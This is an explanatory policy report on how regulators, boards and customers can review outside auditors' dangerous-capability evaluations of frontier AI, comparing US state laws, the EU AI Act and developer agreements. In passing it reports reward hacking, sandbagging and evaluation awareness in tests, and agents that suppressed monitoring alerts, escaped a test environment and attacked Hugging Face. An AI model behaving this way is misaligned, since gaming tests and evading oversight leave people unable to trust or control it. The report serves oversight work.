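# Reviewing an Auditor's Findings on Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of Frontier AI

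## From the developer's test to the review of the audit

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help a person make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or automate AI research. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, run these tests on their own systems and use the results to decide what protections a model needs. Because developers have a financial interest in the results, outside auditors have begun to check the tests or run their own. Someone, such as a regulator, judge, company director or customer, then has to decide how far to believe the auditor, often while knowing less about the technology than the auditor does.

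### What a score means

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, described four kinds of test in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025. Automated tests put questions to a model in bulk, and a second model grades the answers against an expert-written rubric. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a string of text hidden on a target computer. In expert red teaming, a specialist probes the model by hand. Human uplift studies compare people using the model with people using only existing tools, such as internet search. The Institute ran the quicker tests first and moved to the slower ones if something looked worrying. An automated run took a few days, while full red teaming or an uplift study took several weeks. The Institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. It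 also noted that red teamers usually try each scenario only once, which leaves a later reviewer no second run to compare.

Developers use the results to decide whether a model crosses a threshold, the level of capability at which their policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes this as the first of two usual stages. In the second, which applies only if the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds mitigations, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the model can still go on sale. The finding that most deserves a second look is that a model is below the threshold, because that model skips the second stage.

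Deciding whether a score crosses a threshold takes judgement. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps to build a working weapon, so testers use proxies, which may be poor ones. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of pathogen knowledge, which might measure the ability to make a bioweapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. The AI Security Institute hoped to fix in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold, but described this as a longer-term ambition.

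A score also depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance, and on the harness, the software around the model during a test (prompts, tools, memory, retries and budget). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the AI Security Institute raised the budget for attacks on a simulated network from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget the Institute tried. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which keeps the relevant context available during a long run.

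A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the capability, or that the testers gave it poor tools or stopped early, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call a result a lower bound if performance was still rising when the test ended. Using the same plain harness for every model is fine for comparing two models, but a low score from it is weak evidence that a model cannot do something. OpenAI has an interest in this advice, since it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. But the advice tends to increase measured danger, which one would not expect from a developer trying to avoid safeguards, though high capability scores are also good advertising.

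Three terms describe how the model itself may behave in a test. Reward hacking is getting a high score through a shortcut the testers did not intend. Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming. Evaluation awareness is a model recognising, or appearing to recognise, that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

All of these can change a result substantially. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. OpenAI reports that this fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking, so more than half of the original figure depended on a judgement about which runs to count. The effect of such a correction will vary by model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch story,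 gives reward-hacking rates from 0.8% to 62.8% in tests by the startup Gray Swan.

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo also read its reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model produces before it answers. They showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 52% of those samples, against 0% in the comparison samples. Anyone who saw only the scores would have missed this. Models may also respond to who they think is testing them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce that kept the tasks the same and changed who the model believed was asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they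 took for employees of AI labs.

### Who does what

In its simplest form the chain has four steps:

1. The developer tests its model and concludes that the model does or does not cross a threshold.
2. An auditor, independent of the developer, examines that work or runs its own tests, and reports findings.
3. A reviewer checks the auditor's findings.
4. Someone decides whether to deploy the model, and with which safeguards.

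The developer itself usually takes the last step, reviewing the audit. Under the voluntary accord that large AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, internal teams deal with the risks that assessors identify, and an independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the response.

The auditor's step can involve different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum uses "confirmation" for an outside check of what the developer did, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods, or tracing its reasoning from results to conclusions. It uses "robustness" for assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods. A reviewer needs to know which the auditor did, because an auditor who only read the developer's methods would have missed any bug that appears when the test runs, and one who built a new test may have introduced new mistakes. Outside firms also help with testing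 when a developer lacks staff or expertise, but a reviewer should not give this contract work the weight of an audit.

A finding is one separable statement in the auditor's report. "The model solved 12 of 40 tasks", "the elicitation was adequate", and "the model is below the threshold" are three findings. The reviewer can endorse a finding, question it, return it to the auditor for more work, or overturn it. The reviewer might be right to endorse the first of these three and overturn the last.

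Deference means accepting a finding that the reviewer might not have made, because the auditor was better placed to make it. The standard of review sets how wrong a finding must appear before the reviewer may replace it. Under the least deferential standard, fresh review (which lawyers call de novo), the reviewer decides the question anew and gives the earlier answer no weight. Re-performance, by contrast, is a method of checking in which the reviewer repeats a test or calculation that the auditor has done. A reviewer can re-perform a calculation and still defer to the auditor on what the result means.

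### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in this field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, sometimes for the same piece of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms more clearly. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Assessment covers verification, evaluation or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

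A test of a model's hacking skill is thus an evaluation, not an audit, even if an outsider runs it. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" even more strictly, requiring deep and secure access to non-public information. They wrote that no such auditing existed as of December 2025, although they counted METR's review of a risk report by the developer Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. From here on, "auditor" means any independent body that first examines a developer's evaluations or runs its own, however limited its access, because a reviewer will see many audit reports that fall short of the stricter definition.

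Older audit fields classify audits by the auditor's relation to the audited organisation. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO 19011, 2026) calls an audit first-party if the organisation conducts it on itself or has someone conduct it on its behalf. A second-party audit comes from a party with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer. A third-party audit comes from an independent auditing organisation or a government agency. The labels do not indicate the order in which audits take place.

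The auditor in the chain above is normally a third party. The reviewer can be any body that checks the audit, including one with a stake in the outcome. A regulator is a third party, a hospital deciding whether to buy a model is a second party, and the developer's own board is a first party. A stake in the outcome does not disqualify a reviewer, and a customer with a contract at risk may read an audit more sceptically than a busy agency would, but readers of the review should know about that stake.

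ISO also defines a finding as the result of comparing evidence with criteria, and in AI the criteria are often missing. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly criticises the White House accord for calling for independent assessment without defining who may carry it out or what independence requires. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap she identifies is real. Without agreed criteria, a reviewer will often have to find out what standard the auditor used before judging whether the auditor applied it correctly.

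### Evidence on paper and evidence from an exchange

How much a reviewer can check depends a good deal on the form of the evidence. Documentary evidence, such as the score files from an automated test or the minutes of the board meeting that approved a release, has a fixed form, so the reviewer can examine it just as the auditor did. Interactive evidence comes from an exchange that the record captures only in part, such as an interview with the engineer who ran the tests or a walkthrough, in which the auditor watches staff take a piece of work from start to finish. The reviewer can read the auditor's notes of the interview but cannot hear the hesitation before an answer or ask the follow-up question that the auditor forgot.

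Some evidence is part documentary and part interactive. Suppose a biologist spends a day questioning a model about pathogens, and the software logs every prompt and reply. The reviewer can reread the session and grade the answers again, but the log will not show why the biologist dropped a promising line of questions, or what a more persistent tester would have got out of the model. Repeating the session will not settle the matter either, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. A sensible reviewer would treat the log as documentary evidence and the biologist's opinion of what the model could do as interactive evidence. If the log leaves out the reasoning traces, even the documentary evidence is incomplete, as Apollo's result with GPT-5.5 suggests.

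Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. He is surely exaggerating about documents, since a log of failed test runs is useful to anyone who can read it. But if he is even partly right, a good audit will rest on a lot of evidence that the reviewer cannot directly re-examine.

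For example, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms that OpenAI agreed with Apollo in November 2026. Apollo may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An attestation provides a written record of what employees said, but it is signed by the company being assessed. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

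A reviewer may also be unable to get documentary evidence that exists. The record is everything the auditor relied on that someone has kept and can hand over, and it may contain much less than the auditor saw. In July and August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers worked on devices that never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. A regulator with legal powers might obtain the full report, but a customer would probably have to judge the work from the summary.

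### How rare a true second review is

METR and Redwood were reviewing OpenAI, and no third body then publicly reviewed their work, which is normal. Most published "external reviews" examine the developer's own conclusions, and so belong to the second step of the chain. Examples include METR's review of Anthropic's risk report and the outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is closer to auditing an audit because Transluce will check a set of tests rather than a model, but the tests are still the developer's.

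A short search found no public example of a second body formally re-examining an outside auditor's findings on dangerous capabilities. Such reviews may happen in private, under the confidential contracts common in this field. Some people have proposed making them routine. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects auditors of listed companies. Desai wants assessors to face independent quality review.

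For now, most of the evidence on the results of second reviews has to come from reviews of developers' own conclusions and from courts, financial audit and medicine. This evidence applies only imperfectly to reviews of auditors. A developer profits from a favourable answer about its own model, so a reviewer has reason to be suspicious from the start. An auditor with no stake in the release deserves more initial trust, so the rate at which outsiders find fault with developers probably overstates how often a reviewer would find fault with a competent auditor. But the auditor has usually seen less of the model than the developer, and may have missed things for that reason alone.

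## Who may review an audit, and with what powers

Second reviews are probably rare in part because the law hardly provides for them. Legislators have begun to write rules about who may audit a frontier developer and who may read the report, but very little about what happens when someone thinks the auditor is wrong. A reviewer's legal position depends on who appoints the auditor, who receives the report, who (if anyone) may reject or replace a finding and what evidence they can demand, and how the developer or auditor can contest the result.

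### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to be audited. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds no equivalent duty in California or New York. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Still, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state body approves the choice.

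The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially followed the Act's rules, including the requirement to publish a safety framework and keep to it, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Since the framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and how it tests against them, an auditor would have to check that the promised tests took place. The Act does not clearly require the auditor to assess whether the tests were any good, or whether the model is below the threshold, so an Illinois report could contain no finding on the most important question. The audits are also annual and not tied to releases, so a report may concern a model that has been on sale for months.

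Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, which may protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The two offices can request access to the report, but the redactions still apply. Another clause exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them. The drafters evidently thought officials might obtain this material, but gave them no power to demand it. An official who wanted it would have to rely on powers found elsewhere, such as a subpoena (a legal order to hand over evidence).

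A reviewer may find few records to examine. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or to copy or keep documents, and may insist that all the work happen on its premises. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, but nobody has to keep the auditor's notes. This is a serious flaw for a reviewer, who in 2030 might have the auditor's conclusion and a description of the method, but no way to trace how the method led to the conclusion.

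No one in Illinois has an express power to reject or replace a finding. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $1 million maximum is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Nothing in the Act makes a favourable audit a defence, so the Attorney General could sue a developer that its auditor had cleared. The Attorney General might also argue that an audit by a conflicted or unqualified firm was not the audit the Act required, which is the nearest thing to a power to reject findings. The developer can respond in court, but the auditor has no procedure for defending its findings and faces no penalty under the Act for careless ones.

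### California regulates the auditors

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must describe how they use third parties and how far outside evaluators were involved, but they need not use any. DLA Piper (2026) considers the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement.

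SB 53 therefore produces no audit report for anyone to review. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and the Attorney General can sue over violations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. But so far the law gives officials no express power to demand test logs or run tests themselves. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

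Two further laws, both enacted in September 2026, deal with auditors. AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. They may not audit their own work, so a firm that built a developer's test could not later audit that test for the same client.

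AB 1405 requires a much better record than the Illinois act does. The auditor's report must include the documentation needed to show the basis of the results, and must state what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. The auditor must also keep the supporting documentation for at least ten years. These records would be very useful to a second reviewer, but the report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to show it to anyone. A hospital that wanted to check the audit before buying the model would have to ask the company for the report.

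Under AB 1405, the agency can investigate an auditor after receiving a report of a violation, and can obtain the information reasonably necessary to decide whether the auditor broke the rules. If the auditor did, the agency can remove it from the register after giving it written notice and a chance to correct the violation or contest the removal. Licensed accountants go before the state's accountancy board instead. AB 1405 has no procedure for correcting an audit report, even one that led to the auditor's removal.

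The law may also miss many of the people who test for dangerous capabilities. It defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework seems to qualify. An outside biologist's test of whether a model helps with pathogen design fits the definition less clearly, and nothing in the law settles whether it qualifies.

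The companion law, SB 813, creates specially recognised auditors called independent verification organizations. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the law's text and earlier drafts. The same agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating these organizations and the procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension will include misrepresentations in audit reports and failure to keep adequate documentation. Each organization must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its standards, methods and funding, but not on its findings about particular companies. Hiring one is voluntary. Like AB 1405, SB 813 lets the state act against an auditor but not change the auditor's findings.

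Illinois requires audits and California licenses auditors, but neither state does both. A state that did both would come closer to a working system, though it would still need to name someone who can reopen a finding.

### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature amended it to resemble SB 53, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the two as laws under which developers assess and disclose their own risks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers, and the Attorney General can sue. Like SB 53, the Act doesn't require an audit, so there is no auditor's finding to uphold or reject.

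The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill and gives a reviewer no powers. If Congress passes a law on the subject, it could replace the Illinois regime in practice, because the Illinois act lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated. The state may designate only a standard that requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. A federal law that required only disclosure would not qualify, and the White House accord probably would not either, because it requires nothing.

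### The European Union can run its own test

The EU's AI Act goes furthest, because it lets a public body evaluate a model itself. Under Article 92, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks). It may do so to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and can demand documents from the developer and access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. These powers began to apply in August 2026.

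Developers will still choose the evaluators who do most outside testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer searched early for a suitable evaluator and could not find one. A developer that could not find one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Developers send the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators as part of their own report on the model, and a developer that used no external evaluator must justify this.

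If the AI Office doubts an external evaluator's conclusion, it can ask for more documents or, where the conditions of Article 92 are met, test the model again. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers come close to letting the Commission replace a finding, but the Act focuses on the developer's obligations and has no procedure for overturning an evaluator's report. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. If fined, the developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The external evaluator has no comparable right to appeal if the AI Office disregards its work.

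The Commission may not use Article 92 often. Repeating a full dangerous-capability evaluation takes weeks and requires scarce experts, so in most cases the Commission is more likely to request further documentation.

### Promises by the developers

The White House accord does not define who the assessors are, and it puts a committee of the company's board in charge of their findings. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. No outside body can use it to demand the record, and an assessor who disagrees with the board has no one to appeal to. The directors could reject a finding or commission a second opinion, but they would be acting for the company being audited.

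Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a more specific clause on outside review. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic publishes risk reports and in certain circumstances must submit them to outside reviewers. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, who should know the field and have no major conflicts of interest, and gives them the report with few or no redactions. The reviewers then publish a review of the company's reasoning, and Anthropic decides how to respond. Publication puts pressure on the company because customers and officials can see where the reviewers disagreed, whereas a reviewer under the White House accord has no assurance of publication. But Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, so an outside reviewer would need a contract for more durable powers.

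### Safety evidence in a lawsuit

Evidence about dangerous capabilities can also reach a judge without an audit law. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on these claims.

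Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and its published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. He also cites OpenAI's private disclosure to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that, according to the state, this exceeds both the number OpenAI had published and the number outside researchers had found. If that is right, a reviewer working from the public record would have missed some of the incidents.

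The figure also shows how a finding can change as people repeat it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. A court would need the underlying records to know how many were serious.

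Getting those records is difficult even for a state with subpoena powers. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, via the news site CyberScoop, as saying that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho suggests that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

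In its defence, OpenAI has also pointed to an independent report on the incident that it commissioned and published. If the parties argue over that report at trial, the judge will have to decide how much weight to give it, and may be able to demand much more of the underlying record than an ordinary reader could. But developers that see their own candid research quoted in a complaint may publish less of it, and reviewers without legal powers would be the first to suffer.

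### The regimes compared

The table lists the powers under each regime. "Authority" means the public body, board or company with the strongest power to act on the audit.

| Regime | Who appoints the auditor | Who receives the report | Who may reject or replace a finding | What evidence the authority can demand | How to contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody has to | No audit report; the public and the state get the developer's summaries | No provision | No express power over test records | Developer defends a suit by the Attorney General |
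| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No rule for audit reports; the agency and legislature get yearly reports on methods | Nobody; the agency can suspend or end a designation | Documents to verify an application | Agency has yet to write the procedure |
| California AB 1405 | No rule | The audited company | Nobody; the agency can remove the auditor from the register | Information needed to decide whether the auditor broke the rules | Auditor gets notice and can cure or contest removal |
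| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer; then the public and two state offices, with redactions | Nobody expressly; the Attorney General can sue despite a favourable audit | The redacted report | Developer defends the suit; no route for the auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody has to | No audit report; developers make their own disclosures | No provision | No audit record to demand | Developer defends a suit by the Attorney General |
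| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer; the Commission for its own tests | The AI Office | The Commission can test again and order measures | Documents, model access and source code | Developer is heard before a fine and can go to court |
| White House accord | Not defined | A board committee oversees the findings | The company itself | No legal power | No procedure |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Anthropic, then the public | Anthropic decides how to respond | Outside reviewers get the risk report, lightly redacted or whole | Public disagreement |

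### How much a finding counts

Only SB 813 contains a rule on the weight of an audit. In a lawsuit alleging that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore present its audit in court and still lose. The clause does not specify whether the audit is strong or weak evidence. Read literally, it covers only the fact that an audit was performed to the standard, and leaves open how far to trust the auditor's conclusions.

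Earlier drafts of SB 813, which CalMatters reproduces, would have given auditors far more power. One made certification by an approved private body an affirmative defence, so a developer could have escaped liability for an injury by proving that its model was certified at the time. A later draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The enacted version has neither provision, and the legislature was right to drop them because there is little agreement on what a rigorous AI audit involves. Under the affirmative defence, a certificate based on a test that elicited the model's capabilities poorly could have defeated a claim even if the injured person could show that the test was bad.

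No other regime in the table has a rule on how much weight to give an auditor's findings. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no audit, so the omission there is unsurprising. It matters more in Illinois, where from 2028 an auditor may report that a developer complied while the Attorney General tells a judge that it did not, and the Act has no rule on how far the judge should defer to the auditor. AB 1405 regulates how auditors work but not how much weight their conclusions carry. The EU's AI Office may prefer its own test to an external evaluator's, but neither the AI Act nor the Code contains a rule for choosing between two competent tests with conflicting results. The White House accord and Anthropic's policy leave that judgement to the company. A court that has to fill one of these gaps will apply its general rules for technical evidence, but a customer or a board has no such rules and will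 need to choose its own standard of review.

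## Terms to settle before the review starts

A customer or board that wants to check an audit usually has no legal right to see the evidence, so it has to negotiate access with both the auditor and the developer. The auditor holds the notes and test logs, but much of the information in them belongs to the developer, and the auditor has normally agreed to keep it confidential. A reviewer who starts work before settling the terms has little left to bargain with.

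Second reviews are rare, and so are public contracts for them. The closest examples are the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI reached with auditors in the autumn of 2026, mostly for embedded evaluation, in which an auditor's staff work inside the company for weeks or months. The terms vary widely, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) show.

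| Agreement | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow scope; SecureBio needs approval to publish |
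| Anthropic and Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture | Test models and check whether they behave as intended | Early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR has |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Investigate whether models covertly work against their developers | Agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may talk to |
| OpenAI and METR | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed; check whether OpenAI's own systems can detect it | Narrower than METR had proposed; scope of the second task still open in November |
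| OpenAI and Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations; in 2027, study how the results affect release decisions | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| OpenAI and Goodfire, a lab that studies the inner workings of models | Monitor and debug training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

### Independence and funding

A second reviewer has to be independent of both the auditor and the developer. For independence from the developer, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives examples of what independence rules out, such as holding the developer's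 shares or taking its funding. Goodfire would be a poor choice to review an audit of OpenAI's training, because it will be helping OpenAI fix that training.

A reviewer who is independent of the auditor is harder to find because the field is so small. The paper by Brundage and colleagues has authors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI chose. METR also works with the public bodies most likely to review it. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it is a partner of the AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. If the AI Office reviewed a METR evaluation, it would be checking its own adviser's work. A rule that requires reviewers to disclose such ties, and excludes anyone who worked on the audit or recently worked for the auditor, would be more workable than a ban on all ties. A full ban would exclude most of the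 people who understand the tests.

In September Anthropic named Faculty, a subsidiary of Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. A consulting company as large as Accenture may have other business with the developers its subsidiary assesses. A reviewer should therefore ask about every contract between the two groups of companies, since the audit contract may be the smallest.

The simplest way to fund the review is for the developer to pay, which ensures there is money but gives the reviewer a reason to please the developer. METR relies on donations instead. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although developers give it model access and free tokens. Donations can evidently support a large organisation, since METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71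 million in six months.

But donations do not remove evaluators' dependence on access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator who annoys a developer may not get access again. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings, and protection from retaliation.

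A reviewer hired only once has less reason to worry about displeasing the developer, since it may never need the developer's business again. The review should probably be paid for by whoever will rely on it, such as the hospital buying the model or the regulator. If the developer has to pay, the parties should fix the fee in advance and, as Illinois requires for audits, keep it independent of the result.

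### Scope

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has a fixed scope. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control and that models have not attempted this during internal use. In the first of its two OpenAI assessments, METR can decide what to investigate and how to test the model, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the scope in a footnote as "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

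A fixed list of questions is quicker and lets the developer prepare the right records, but an evaluator who finds something odd outside the list may have to leave it alone. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process, but to set their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge. A second reviewer could start from a list of the disputed findings and keep the right to add to it. The scope should also cover tests the auditor considered but left out, since a report can be accurate on every test it describes and still miss the dangerous capability.

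The parties also need to agree how much the reviewer should take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for this:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on information from the company. They consider it the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
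- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

A second review does not automatically raise an audit's assurance level. If the auditor accepted the developer's word that the tested model was the model on sale, a reviewer who works from the auditor's file accepts it too. After such a review, an AAL-1 audit still provides only AAL-1 assurance, and a customer who wants more must negotiate for evidence that the auditor never had.

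### Access to the record

When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model covertly undermines the people using it), Anthropic supplied three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal material, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). A second reviewer should ask for all three, but the existing material is the most valuable because nobody wrote it for an auditor. The reviewer also needs the questions that prompted the written answers, since a careful answer to a narrow question can look like a general assurance.

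Getting a complete record may take several attempts. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They also had too much material to read. Mother Jones quotes the researchers as saying that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers' judgement.

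A second reviewer can use the contract to guard against both problems. The auditor and developer should each sign a list of the records they hold and state that it is complete. Any deadline should run from the day the records arrive. If AI agents did part of the auditor's reading, the reviewer should also get the agents' instructions and outputs, because an error there could have spread through the whole report.

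### Access to the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time, which developers often bundle together.

Black-box access lets evaluators question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how probable the model rated each possible next token. White-box access is full access, including to the network's internal activity, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further). Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels, and match each level to a phrase that the EU's Code of Practice uses, but doesn't explain, for "appropriate" access.

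| Level | Model access and information | When it might suit | Phrase in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box, substantial information | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box, comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

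The main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous capability. An evaluator limited to the public product may see only refusals, and rate limits may allow too few runs for a statistically significant result. A "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, gives a better idea of what the model can do. But a malicious evaluator could use that version in a cyberattack, and sharing log-probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and logs of evaluators' activity.

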